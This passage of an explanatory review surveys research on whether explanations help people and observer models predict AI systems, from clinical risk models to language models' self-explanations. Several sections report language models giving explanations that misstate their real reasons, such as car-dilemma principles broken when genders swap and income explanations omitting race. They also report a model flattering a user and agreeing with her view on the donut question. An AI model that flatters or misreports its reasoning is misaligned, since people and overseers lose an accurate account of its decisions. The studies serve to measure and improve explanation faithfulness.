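Lengerich and colleagues have automated part of the search. Their method detects sudden jumps in a curve and places where the risk peaks and then falls. In three decades of intensive care records from one hospital, it found patterns much like the asthma rule. Doctors treated patients with a blood sodium level above 155 more aggressively than patients at 145, so those with the higher level were less likely to die, even though that level is more dangerous. A similar pattern for creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, was stronger in the newest data than in the previous version. Such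 rules therefore also appear in records from after the 1980s.

But this method would not flag asthma, because asthma is a yes-or-no feature, and a curve with only two points cannot rise and then fall. Someone still has to know that asthma should raise the risk.

### Clinicians and the rules of a ventilator model

Doctors do not always notice a system's mistakes, even when they see evidence of them. In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. The treatment worked equally well for all patients in the first experiment and had no effect in the second. In both, physicians gave it more often to the "sensitive" patients and judged it more effective for them. Most did not use the recoveries they saw to correct the classification.

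Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, asked clinicians for their own judgement instead. Their model predicted whether a child in intensive care would be successfully off the ventilator 12 hours later. It used 46 rules, each picking out a group of children. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists read a description of each group and said whether its chances of success were better or worse than average. They did not see the model's estimates, so the estimates could not influence them in the way the model's prices may have influenced people in the apartment experiments.

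Digitale and colleagues then ranked the groups from the lowest chance of success to the highest, once by the clinicians' answers and once by the children's outcomes in the training data. The rankings broadly agreed, with some striking exceptions. One group, with very low scores on a scale of consciousness, ranked fourth lowest by the clinicians' answers but 30th by the training data. The researchers thought this rule might be spurious, because the model's and clinicians' rankings differed much less for another group with similarly low scores.

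Removing the three most disputed rules raised the model's AUC from 0.791 to 0.799 at a second hospital that supplied none of its training data. At the original hospital, the AUC fell from 0.817 to 0.814, which could be chance. These results are consistent with the clinicians having caught patterns specific to the original hospital, though the researchers considered the gain at the second hospital too small to matter for patients.

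The most disputed rule concerned children who had typically been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. In the training data, none of them was successfully off it 12 hours later, but when the clinicians ranked 46 groups from lowest to highest chance of success, they put these children 43rd. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misunderstood the description and imagined children whom a doctor had already judged ready to come off. Yet the success rate was 20% among the original hospital's test patients and 40% at the second hospital, so the clinicians may have been right to doubt the rule even if they misread it.

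Another weakness affected all 46 of the model's rules, and no one could have found it by reading them one at a time. The researchers counted a case as unsuccessful if nobody had tried to take the child off the ventilator, so, as they acknowledge, the model mainly predicts when clinicians choose to try, not whether an attempt would succeed. As with asthma, clinicians' decisions had shaped the outcomes the model learned from. To recognise the problem, a clinician would have had to know how the researchers defined success.

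## The same explanations shown to people with and without expertise

A patient, a data scientist and a doctor would probably draw different conclusions from the asthma rule, but nobody has tested this. To find out whether expertise changes how well people can predict a model's output, researchers have to keep the explanations the same and vary what people know. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, did this by giving lay people the same types of explanation in two tasks, one on a subject that most of them thought they knew something about and one on a subject that they did not.

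### Reoffending and forest cover

In the familiar task, participants judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the unfamiliar one, they judged whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forest cover. The main experiments had 782 participants for reoffending and 561 for forest cover.

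Each participant went through 32 cases. For each one, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then made a final prediction. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw one of four types of explanation. The examples in the table are invented.

| Explanation | What it tells people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How much each input matters to the model in general | Earlier convictions matter most, then age |
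| Feature contribution | How far each input pushed this prediction, and in which direction | Four earlier convictions added 0.9 to this defendant's score |
| Nearest neighbours | What happened in similar past cases | Two of the three most similar defendants reoffended |
| Counterfactuals | Which changes would have reversed the prediction | With one earlier conviction, the model would have predicted no reoffending |

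At the end, participants answered questions about the model that had right and wrong answers, and separately rated their own understanding. The questions tested a broader kind of understanding than the ability to simulate the model, because a person can know which input matters most without being able to predict a single output.

Wang and Yin concluded that how well explanations work depends heavily on how much people know about the subject. Their journal article, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports three experiments with models of differing complexity. They judged explanations by whether they helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. Many of the explanations did none of these things when people knew little about the subject. Feature contributions did more of them on the familiar subject, even when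 the model was complex.

This is evidence that knowledge of the situation matters, but the two tasks also differed in their inputs, their models and perhaps their difficulty. The participants' expertise was also mostly self-assessed, and few people with opinions about crime have read a probation file. A cleaner experiment would give both tasks to probation officers and foresters. If subject knowledge makes the difference, each group should benefit more from the explanations in its own field.

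### How a familiar subject fills the gaps

One plausible reason for the result is that a feature contribution describes only the case being shown. Suppose two models each add two contributions to a starting value of −0.5 and output "yes" if the total is above zero.

| | Will the defendant reoffend? | Is the main tree spruce or fir? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| First input | 4 earlier convictions: +0.9 | Altitude of 2,950 metres: +0.9 |
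| Second input | Age 24: +0.3 | 300 metres from water: +0.3 |
| Total | 0.7, so yes | 0.7, so yes |

A researcher now asks what each model would output if the defendant had no earlier convictions, or if the forest were at 2,400 metres. In both cases the rest of the sum is −0.2, so the output becomes "no" unless the changed input still contributes more than 0.2, and the explanation does not give this new contribution. Nearly everyone would guess that a clean record lowers the score and answer "no". To make a similar guess about the forest, a person needs to know that spruce and fir tend to grow higher up than pines. Someone who doesn't know this may not know whether 2,950 metres is high for a forest.

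Here knowledge of the situation makes up for missing knowledge of the algorithm, but only if the model has learned what people expect. Expertise can make someone worse at predicting a model, particularly where the model is wrong. Asked how asthma changes the risk the pneumonia model predicts, a doctor might well say that it raises it, while a lay person with no opinion who had seen the model subtract points for asthma in another patient would correctly say that it lowers it.

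People can also predict a model on a familiar subject by giving their own answer, without learning anything from the explanation. Comparing them with people who saw no explanation helps to detect this. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* avoids the problem by using a task in which neither subject knowledge nor visual intuition helps. Participants predicted an AI system's decisions in 20 test trials with its answers hidden, so anyone who beat chance had presumably learned something about its rule. Like the experiments with letters and aliens, this one measures simulation well because it removes the differences in background that might make one stakeholder better at predicting the model than another.

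### Data scientists and the tools made for them

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether people who build models for a living are good at reading explanations designed for them. They used two common tools, InterpretML and SHAP. InterpretML fits additive models, like the one for pneumonia, and draws a curve for each input. SHAP works with other types of model and divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

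Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about problems they met at work, then built these problems into a task based on the 1994 US census. A model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model with one of the tools and a printed tutorial, then answered questions. The researchers counted a problem as found if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it, or wanted more tests.

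| Problem | How it appeared in the task | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | For a tenth of the high earners, the age was replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Old data | Participants had to say whether the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Two inputs both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
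| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours came in bands such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Participants had to suggest improvements from 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Participants found about two and a half of the six problems on average, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. They did best on the old data, where the question came close to suggesting a problem.

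However, someone can miss a problem in the data and still be able to simulate the model. The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the model's predictions, which one participant accepted, saying "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The participant was right about the model. It did favour people aged 38, and someone who had read the spike off the chart could have predicted that. But the participant did not know that many of the people recorded as 38 were not that age.

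Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists, asking what the score shown for each input in the charts represented. For charts explaining a single prediction, 5.6% of participants described it accurately. For charts of one input, and for charts ranking all the inputs, only 1.9% did. Around half did not understand the charts at all, and these people often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or for the true answers in the data, which would matter more for simulation.

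Suppose a 38-year-old gets +1.0 for age, −0.9 for education and −0.6 for working hours, and the model starts from −1.1. The total is −1.6, which converts to a 17% chance of a high income, so the model predicts a low one. Someone who mistook the age score for the model's prediction would expect a high income. Nobody knows how many participants would have made this mistake, because the survey did not have them predict outputs. Its questions with right answers, such as which input the tool ranked third, tested whether people could read the charts.

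### Why they misread the charts

Some participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Few people seem to have absorbed the tutorials' explanation of the scores. Many also didn't notice that the charts used different scales, so they misjudged how much each input had contributed.

Kaur and colleagues also tested how people respond to nonsensical explanations. For 97 of the 197 participants, they rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable and no more likely to voice suspicions. Across the whole survey, 18.3% rated the model's readiness for use as low and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds thought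 it more or less ready.

People who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, answered more of the questions about the charts correctly. They were also less confident that the explanations and the models were reasonable. The paper calls both correlations with confidence strong, but at −0.17 and −0.27 they account for only about 3% and 7% of the variation between people. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and individuals did not always fit the pattern. One participant with two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts.

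Participants who were more confident that they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. A manager could therefore use confidence to help choose between two data scientists, but it would be a poor guide to whether either understood the chart well enough.

The survey excluded people with little or no experience of machine learning, so it compares more and less experienced practitioners. It doesn't show how much better they would do than a nurse or a loan applicant. It does show that a job title is weak evidence that someone can read an explanation, which supports Suresh and colleagues' objection to deriving people's needs from their roles.

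### Three robots with one algorithm

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) directly compared people with and without an AI background in *The Who in XAI*. They recruited 96 students from a university AI course and 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. All were adults aged 25 or under, and the two groups had similar levels of education. The students had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, in which a program uses rewards to learn which actions work best.

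Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet, and watched videos of three robots crossing boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and made exactly the same moves, but each had a different commentary:

- One gave reasons for its moves in ordinary language.
- One only announced its moves, for example "I will move right".
- One displayed the numbers that the algorithm used to choose its moves, without labels.

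Participants ranked the robots from first to third on how understandable and intelligent they seemed, and on three other qualities. The robot that gave reasons did best overall in both groups, but the groups differed over the other two robots. On understandability, the students' odds of giving the robot with numbers a higher rank were almost nine times those of the lay people. For the robot that announced its moves, the lay people's odds were about three times those of the students.

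Even the students found the announcements easier to understand than the numbers, but they ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent, and many thought its numbers would help them diagnose faults. One lay person, by contrast, judged the robot with numbers intelligent because its output was incomprehensible. Lay people liked the announcements because they could check that the robot did what it had announced.

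One student wrote that the robot with numbers clearly had a working algorithm, but that they "did not know what it was going to do in the future". The student was therefore, by their own account, unable to simulate the robot.

Anyone could have used the numbers for forward simulation if they had known what the numbers meant. Each number was the algorithm's estimate of how good an action was, and the robot took the action with the highest number. If a viewer knows that 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.3 stand for left, right, up and down, they can predict that the robot will move right. A few students worked out that the robot followed the highest number, but most did not. A one-line caption with this information would probably have improved people's predictions more than the AI course did. It would not have explained why moving right was better because, as Ehsan and colleagues point out, the numbers do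 not contain that information.

Ehsan and colleagues showed that an AI background changes which explanations people find understandable. They did not ask anyone to predict a move, so they did not test whether it also changes how well people can predict the robot.

### What each study measured

| Study | How expertise varied | Test with right answers | Felt understanding | What differed with expertise |
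|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yin | Familiar or unfamiliar subject | Questions about the model | Self-rating | On the familiar subject, one type of explanation achieved more of its aims |
| Kaur and colleagues | Experience with machine learning | Questions about reading charts | Confidence ratings | Experienced people read charts better and were slightly more sceptical |
| Ehsan and colleagues | AI course or no knowledge of AI | None | Rankings | Students found numbers more understandable than lay people did |

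People's ratings and performance sometimes improve together. In an experiment on nutrition decisions, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found that explanations raised the share of correct answers from 68% to 74% and people's average rating of the AI system's helpfulness from 3.26 to 3.78.

But the way researchers ask for an opinion can make a small difference look large. The same experiment compared deductive explanations, which apply a general rule, with inductive ones, which give examples. Participants gave deductive explanations an average helpfulness rating of 3.92 and inductive ones 3.65, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance. When they had to choose one, 68% chose the deductive kind. Ehsan and colleagues did not allow ties in their rankings either, so a student who found the numbers barely clearer than the announcements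 counted the same as one who found them much clearer.

Researchers still often rely on how well people feel they understand. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) studies explanations that language models write for charts like those in Kaur and colleagues' survey. The outcomes named in its full title are perceived understanding and perceived trust.

### What a direct comparison would take

None of the three main studies compared how often experts and non-experts correctly predict the same model. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) found that few papers dealt with users' differing knowledge of AI, and even fewer with the variety of stakeholders. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) still described the understanding of how users' characteristics relate to explanations as limited. Keller and colleagues measured performance in their checkpoint experiment,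 but they compared people by numeracy rather than by knowledge of the subject or of AI. Arguments and cases like the clinic's score give good support to the claim that simulatability depends on the stakeholder, but researchers have asserted it more often than they have measured it.

Cost only partly excuses the lack of a prediction test comparing experts with lay people. If scores on such a test had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, a researcher would need about 35 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between them. Ehsan and colleagues had more than enough participants for this. They could have paused the videos before some of the robot's moves and asked participants where it would go next.

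Finding out whether an explanation helps one group more than another is harder. This means comparing the groups' simulatability gains, or their accuracy with an explanation minus their accuracy without it. Suppose an explanation raises lay people's accuracy from 55% to 70% and doctors' from 72% to 80%. The doctors predict the model better in both conditions, but the explanation helps the lay people more (15 points versus 8). Detecting that 7-point difference equally reliably would take about 144 people in each of four groups, so 288 of them would have to be doctors. Lay people are easy to recruit online, but few research teams could find and pay that many doctors.

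The test would also need enough cases like the patients with asthma, where the model's prediction differs from medical opinion. In other cases, doctors could score well just by giving their own opinion.

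## Language models' explanations tested by prediction

Nobody can step through the billions of calculations in a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. But a language model, unlike a credit score, can produce an explanation of its answer in words. Researchers call this a self-explanation, and they apply the simulatability test to it rather than to the model. They ask whether an observer who reads the explanation can predict the model's output for another question.

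### People tested before and after

The method predates today's chatbots. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 students on two neural networks. One judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the same network outputs before and after seeing explanations, so that any improvement would come from the explanations.

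In some earlier studies, people predicted a model's output on the same cases that the explanations were about, and many explanations reveal that output. Hase and Bansal used different cases for their forward-simulation test. They also chose cases so that the model was wrong half the time, and students could not predict its output just by judging the film themselves.

Only two of the five types of explanation they compared produced clear gains. LIME, which lists the inputs that mattered most to a prediction and their weights, raised students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from about 71%. A method that shows the most similar known example raised their accuracy on changed inputs by almost 10 points, from about 63%. With so few students, the study could have missed smaller gains from the other methods. The students' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether they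 answered correctly after reading it.

An explanation can be accurate and still be useless for prediction. For example, the network rated the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that rating. The students then had to predict the rating of a version in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet". The explanation didn't help them because it covered only sentences containing "bittersweet".

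### Explanations that give the answer away

Explanations in ordinary language often contain the answer, because a good reason for an answer tends to mention it. For example, one question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. A model chose "exhaustion" and explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. An observer could pick that option from the explanation without reading the question.

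Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They estimate that human-written explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in one collection and 97% in another, so a test that excluded leaking explanations would have few left to score. Instead, they group explanations by whether they leak, measure the simulatability gain in each group, and give the two groups equal weight.

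Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 75% to 95%, while the other 20 lower it from 65% to 60%. The ordinary gain is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 5 = 15 points, but the leakage-adjusted gain is (20 − 5) / 2 = 7.5 points.

The adjustment can reverse the conclusion about a model's explanations. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, an observer given one model's explanations predicted 94% of that model's outputs. But the adjusted score was about −16 points, because the explanations that did not leak tended to mislead the observer. The observer was itself a small language model, which made it practical to score thousands of explanations.

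### Eagles, penguins and pork belly

Another way to limit leakage is to explain one question and test the observer on a different one. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this form of counterfactual simulation to explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. The test checks whether the model gives that answer, even though real penguins can't fly.

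In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It explained that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was factually correct and sensible, but it would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 answers a similar question.

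Chen and colleagues scored explanations on precision and generality. Precision is the share of new questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer. Generality measures how varied those questions are, because an explanation that applies only to a narrow case, such as bacon in Casablanca, could be precise but not very useful. On yes-or-no questions that required general knowledge, precision ranged from 77% to 84%. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the models easier to predict.

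These precision figures lack a baseline. A reader who had seen only GPT-4's first answer might have guessed many of its other answers, so precision could be 80% even if the explanation didn't help.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, supplied the baseline by combining a new question with a comparison of predictions made with and without the explanation. Their test has six steps:

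1. A language model receives a question about a case, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease.
2. It gives an answer and an explanation.
3. The researchers choose a similar case, usually a real one that differs in one or two features, such as the patient's age.
4. An observer, which is another language model, sees both cases and the first answer, and predicts the model's answer to the second case.
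5. The observer makes the prediction again with the explanation.
6. The model answers the second question, and the researchers mark both predictions.

They call the resulting score Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG). If *A* is the observers' accuracy, then

NSG = (*A* with explanation − *A* without explanation) / (1 − *A* without explanation)

Suppose observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them. The gain is 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09. The largest possible gain was 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, so the normalized gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The observers made 30 mistakes per 100 predictions without explanations and 21 with them, so the explanations removed 30% of the mistakes. A score of 1 means the explanations removed all the mistakes, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

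Six of the seven datasets consist of records that the researchers turned into short descriptions. They cover heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, and the results of a bank's marketing campaign. The seventh contains computer-generated moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset and tested 18 models with five observers.

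They preferred real records because an artificially changed record can describe a person who could not exist. When they applied an earlier method to the breast cancer data, it produced a record of a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

### What the explanations were worth

Each of the 18 models' explanations helped the observers on average, with normalized gains from 11% to 37%. The table shows six of the models. The number after Qwen or Gemma is the model's size in billions of parameters.

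| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five observers wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

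Very small models did badly, but beyond a modest size, scores did not clearly rise or fall with size. Gemma 3 4B had the highest score, 36.5%, though it is far smaller than the leading commercial models. Letting models reason for longer made little difference.

The researchers ran the commercial models in January 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors. Because the scores show no trend, it is hard to guess whether newer models would score higher or lower.

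Scores varied more between subjects than between most models. The average was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. For some models, explanations of moral choices made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, meaning observers who would make 30 mistakes without its explanations would make about 39 with them. Mayne and colleagues warn that the datasets differ in many ways, so the moral subject matter may not be the cause. However, two models also scored low on questions about social stereotypes (9.4% and 2.9%).

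Some prediction mistakes are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time. The researchers estimated that an observer who always knew a model's most likely answer would score 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models' explanations scored only about 35%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

The models also stated how confident they were in their answers. Their explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 12 points when the models reported high confidence and by 4.5 points when they reported low confidence. The confident answers were no more likely to be correct. A model's stated confidence may therefore be a better guide to how useful its explanation is than to whether its answer is correct, although the smaller models did not follow this pattern consistently.

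### The same dilemma with the genders swapped

In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail. If the car continues ahead, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people.

The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men. Someone who had read the explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to continue again, but it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar reason for its first choice and then switched in the same way.

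In both versions, each model chose the outcome in which the men died. A preference for sparing women would explain both choices, but a principle of staying on course would explain only the first. Each model answered each version once in the main test, so either switch could be due to chance, though it is less likely that both were.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. The rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8% to 15.1% across the ten models for which they report it. The name is slightly too strong, because the definition in their appendix also covers cases that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation. In those cases, the explanation failed to correct a mistake but may not have caused it. In the car dilemma, however, the explanation itself pointed to the wrong answer.

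An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her executive job as the main reason. It predicted that an otherwise identical Black, divorced woman did not. The explanation for the first woman mentioned neither race nor marital status, so all five observers expected the same answer for both women. Because race and marital status both changed, the pair does not show which one affected the prediction.

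The wider results give little support to the idea that models conceal bias, though this example might suggest it. On the income data, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age changed. The researchers think models mostly fail to express how they use the features most relevant to the task.

### Explanations borrowed from another model

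Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help an observer, even one unrelated to how the model reached its answer. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with own explanations | Gain with another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
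| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

One pair of cases shows where the advantage comes from. In the first, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main reason, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stressed that her pay was low for someone of her age and education. The second case described an employee who had more education and had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer to the second case correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

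Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage is small but consistent, and it appears even for Gemma 3, which does not write out reasoning before it answers. Explanations from other models delivered between 88% and 95% of the gain, so another capable model could have written most of what helped the observers.

### Highlighted sentences and step-by-step reasoning

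Instead of asking a model for a self-explanation, researchers can delete parts of a text, see how the model's output changes, and report the parts that mattered most. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) turned such results into sentences and compared them with the models' self-explanations. Three small models answered questions about encyclopedia passages, and an observer predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of answers that the observer predicted exactly.

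| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The model's justification after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, reworded by another model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The most influential words, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

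The reworded evidence read more smoothly than the template but helped the observer much less. Single words probably gave too little context.

The success of step-by-step reasoning seems to contradict Mayne and colleagues, who found that Qwen 3's explanations for users were more predictive than its raw reasoning. That reasoning was over five times as long, which may have made its useful parts harder to find. The reading task also makes it easier for reasoning to leak an answer, because two questions about one passage can be nearly the same. In one example, the observer had to predict the model's answer to a question about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. The model's reasoning included the remark that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, so the observer needed little inference to predict correctly that the model would give no answer.

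Hong and Roth also gave the observer one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the observer predicted Llama and an average of 18.2 when it predicted the other two models. So about three quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama, which fits the results with borrowed explanations. The three models are older than most of those Mayne and colleagues tested, so this comparison does not bring the figures up to date.

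### Predicting free text

All these tests use questions with short answers, but nobody can predict the exact words of a summary that a model writes. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore break an explanation into pieces of information and check how many of them the next output reflects. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo explains that a summary should include the key event, a reader will expect its summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics to mention the ceremony.

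In news summaries, 81% to 89% of the expected pieces appeared, depending on whether the model explained before or after writing. In medical suggestions, 51% to 59% did. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the test suits skills, such as summarising, better than tasks that depend on knowledge. Two patients with slightly different symptoms may need quite different advice, and an explanation of the advice for one can't cover everything the model has learned about medicine.

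The high score for summaries needs a baseline as well. Even without an explanation, most people would expect a news summary to include the key event, so some of the 81% to 89% probably did not depend on the explanations.

### Training models to be predictable

Researchers can also train models to give explanations that help an observer predict their answers. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) did this for the reasoning that models write before an answer. They added a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. An observer read the model's reasoning and predicted what the model would have answered without the cue. When the prediction was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and the researchers trained it on the rewrites that led to correct predictions. They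 also trained it not to claim an influence that the cue did not have.

In one question, a woman said she had eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving for the morning. She asked whether this was wrong and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her and did not mention that her opinion had affected its answer. After training, it gave reasons why eating the donut was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and then agreed with her. As the researchers intended, the training made the flattery visible but did not remove it.

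On questions with cues, training raised the observer's score by about 35 points. The score combines how often the observer detects a cue's influence with how often it avoids false alarms. On one dataset, the observer caught 87% of the answers a cue had changed, up from 12%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Training also worked for cues the model had not seen before.

For ordinary related questions, the improvement was only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, since an observer who never saw the reasoning improved as well. Learning to report cues also did not carry over to ordinary questions.

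Training also helped little with cues against an answer. When a note marked one option as incorrect, the observer's score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. A model that had learned to report whatever influenced it should have reported both kinds of cue, but this one seems to have learned mainly to report cues in favour.

### Predictive value and faithfulness

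An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the model's output. Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model. This is reasonable, but an explanation that helps an observer predict the model is not necessarily faithful. Zhou and Danks's *x*² − *y*² example showed that someone can predict every output without knowing how the system computes it.

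Using real cases makes this problem harder to detect. Suppose a model predicts whether breast cancer will return based on whether the patient has gone through menopause, but its explanation cites her age. In most records, the older patients have gone through menopause and the younger ones have not. An observer who believes the explanation will usually predict the model's output correctly, so the explanation will score well even though it cites the wrong feature. A 35-year-old patient who has gone through menopause would expose the mistake, but the records may not include one. An artificial case could fill the gap, but it might describe a patient who could not exist.

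A faithful explanation can also fail the test. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's parameters would be perfectly faithful and almost useless to a human reader. In another car dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation was that it had picked an option arbitrarily because both led to five deaths and gender should not count. This explanation may have been true, but nobody can reliably predict an arbitrary choice. To check the explanation, researchers would have to ask the same question many times and see whether the answers varied.

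The strongest evidence of faithfulness in these studies is therefore the advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points that a model's own explanations have over those from other models. The full gain of 11% to 37% shows that explanations are useful, but most of it also appears with other models' explanations, which cannot reflect what happened inside the model that gave the answer. Evidence of unfaithfulness can be more direct. If a model gives a principle as its reason but consistently breaks it when only the genders change, the principle cannot be the whole reason for its choice.

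How much this matters depends on the stakeholder. A nurse who wants to know what a model will output for the next patient can use any explanation that predicts the output, whoever wrote it, but a safety researcher who reads a model's reasoning for signs of deception needs the model's real reasons. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport, and leave open whether the results would hold for a model that was trying to hide something.

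### How the choice of test cases changes the score

The formula makes the score depend on how easy the cases are. A gain of 9 percentage points gives a normalized gain of 0.30 if observers start at 70% accuracy, but 0.60 if they start at 85%. Two models could therefore get very different scores even if their explanations added the same number of correct predictions. When the baseline is close to 100%, a few lucky predictions can change the score greatly.

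Mayne and colleagues also tested cases that differed from the original in up to one, three or five features, and Qwen 3 32B's score fell as that limit rose. One would expect this, because an explanation of one patient's diagnosis covers less of what is relevant to another patient the more the two differ. A researcher who wanted a high score could therefore test only cases close to the original.

Chen and colleagues had a language model write new questions to fit each explanation, then dropped any whose answer could not be inferred from the explanation. They kept about 59% of the questions in the general-knowledge task. Because the rest were not scored, an explanation lost no precision by leaving something out. Mayne and colleagues chose cases without regard to the explanation and required a prediction for every one, so omissions could lower the score.

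Hase and Potts went further with their ordinary questions and kept only those on which the observer's own answer differed from the model's, so that the observer could not succeed by giving its own answer.

Explanations can score well overall and still leave out something serious. Suppose a model's explanations never mention race, and race changes in only 4 of 100 test cases. Observers get 70 cases right without the explanations and 82 with them. The normalized gain is 12 / 30 = 0.40, which would have been the best overall score of any model in the study. But an auditor who tested only the four cases where race changed would find that observers with the explanations got all of them wrong.

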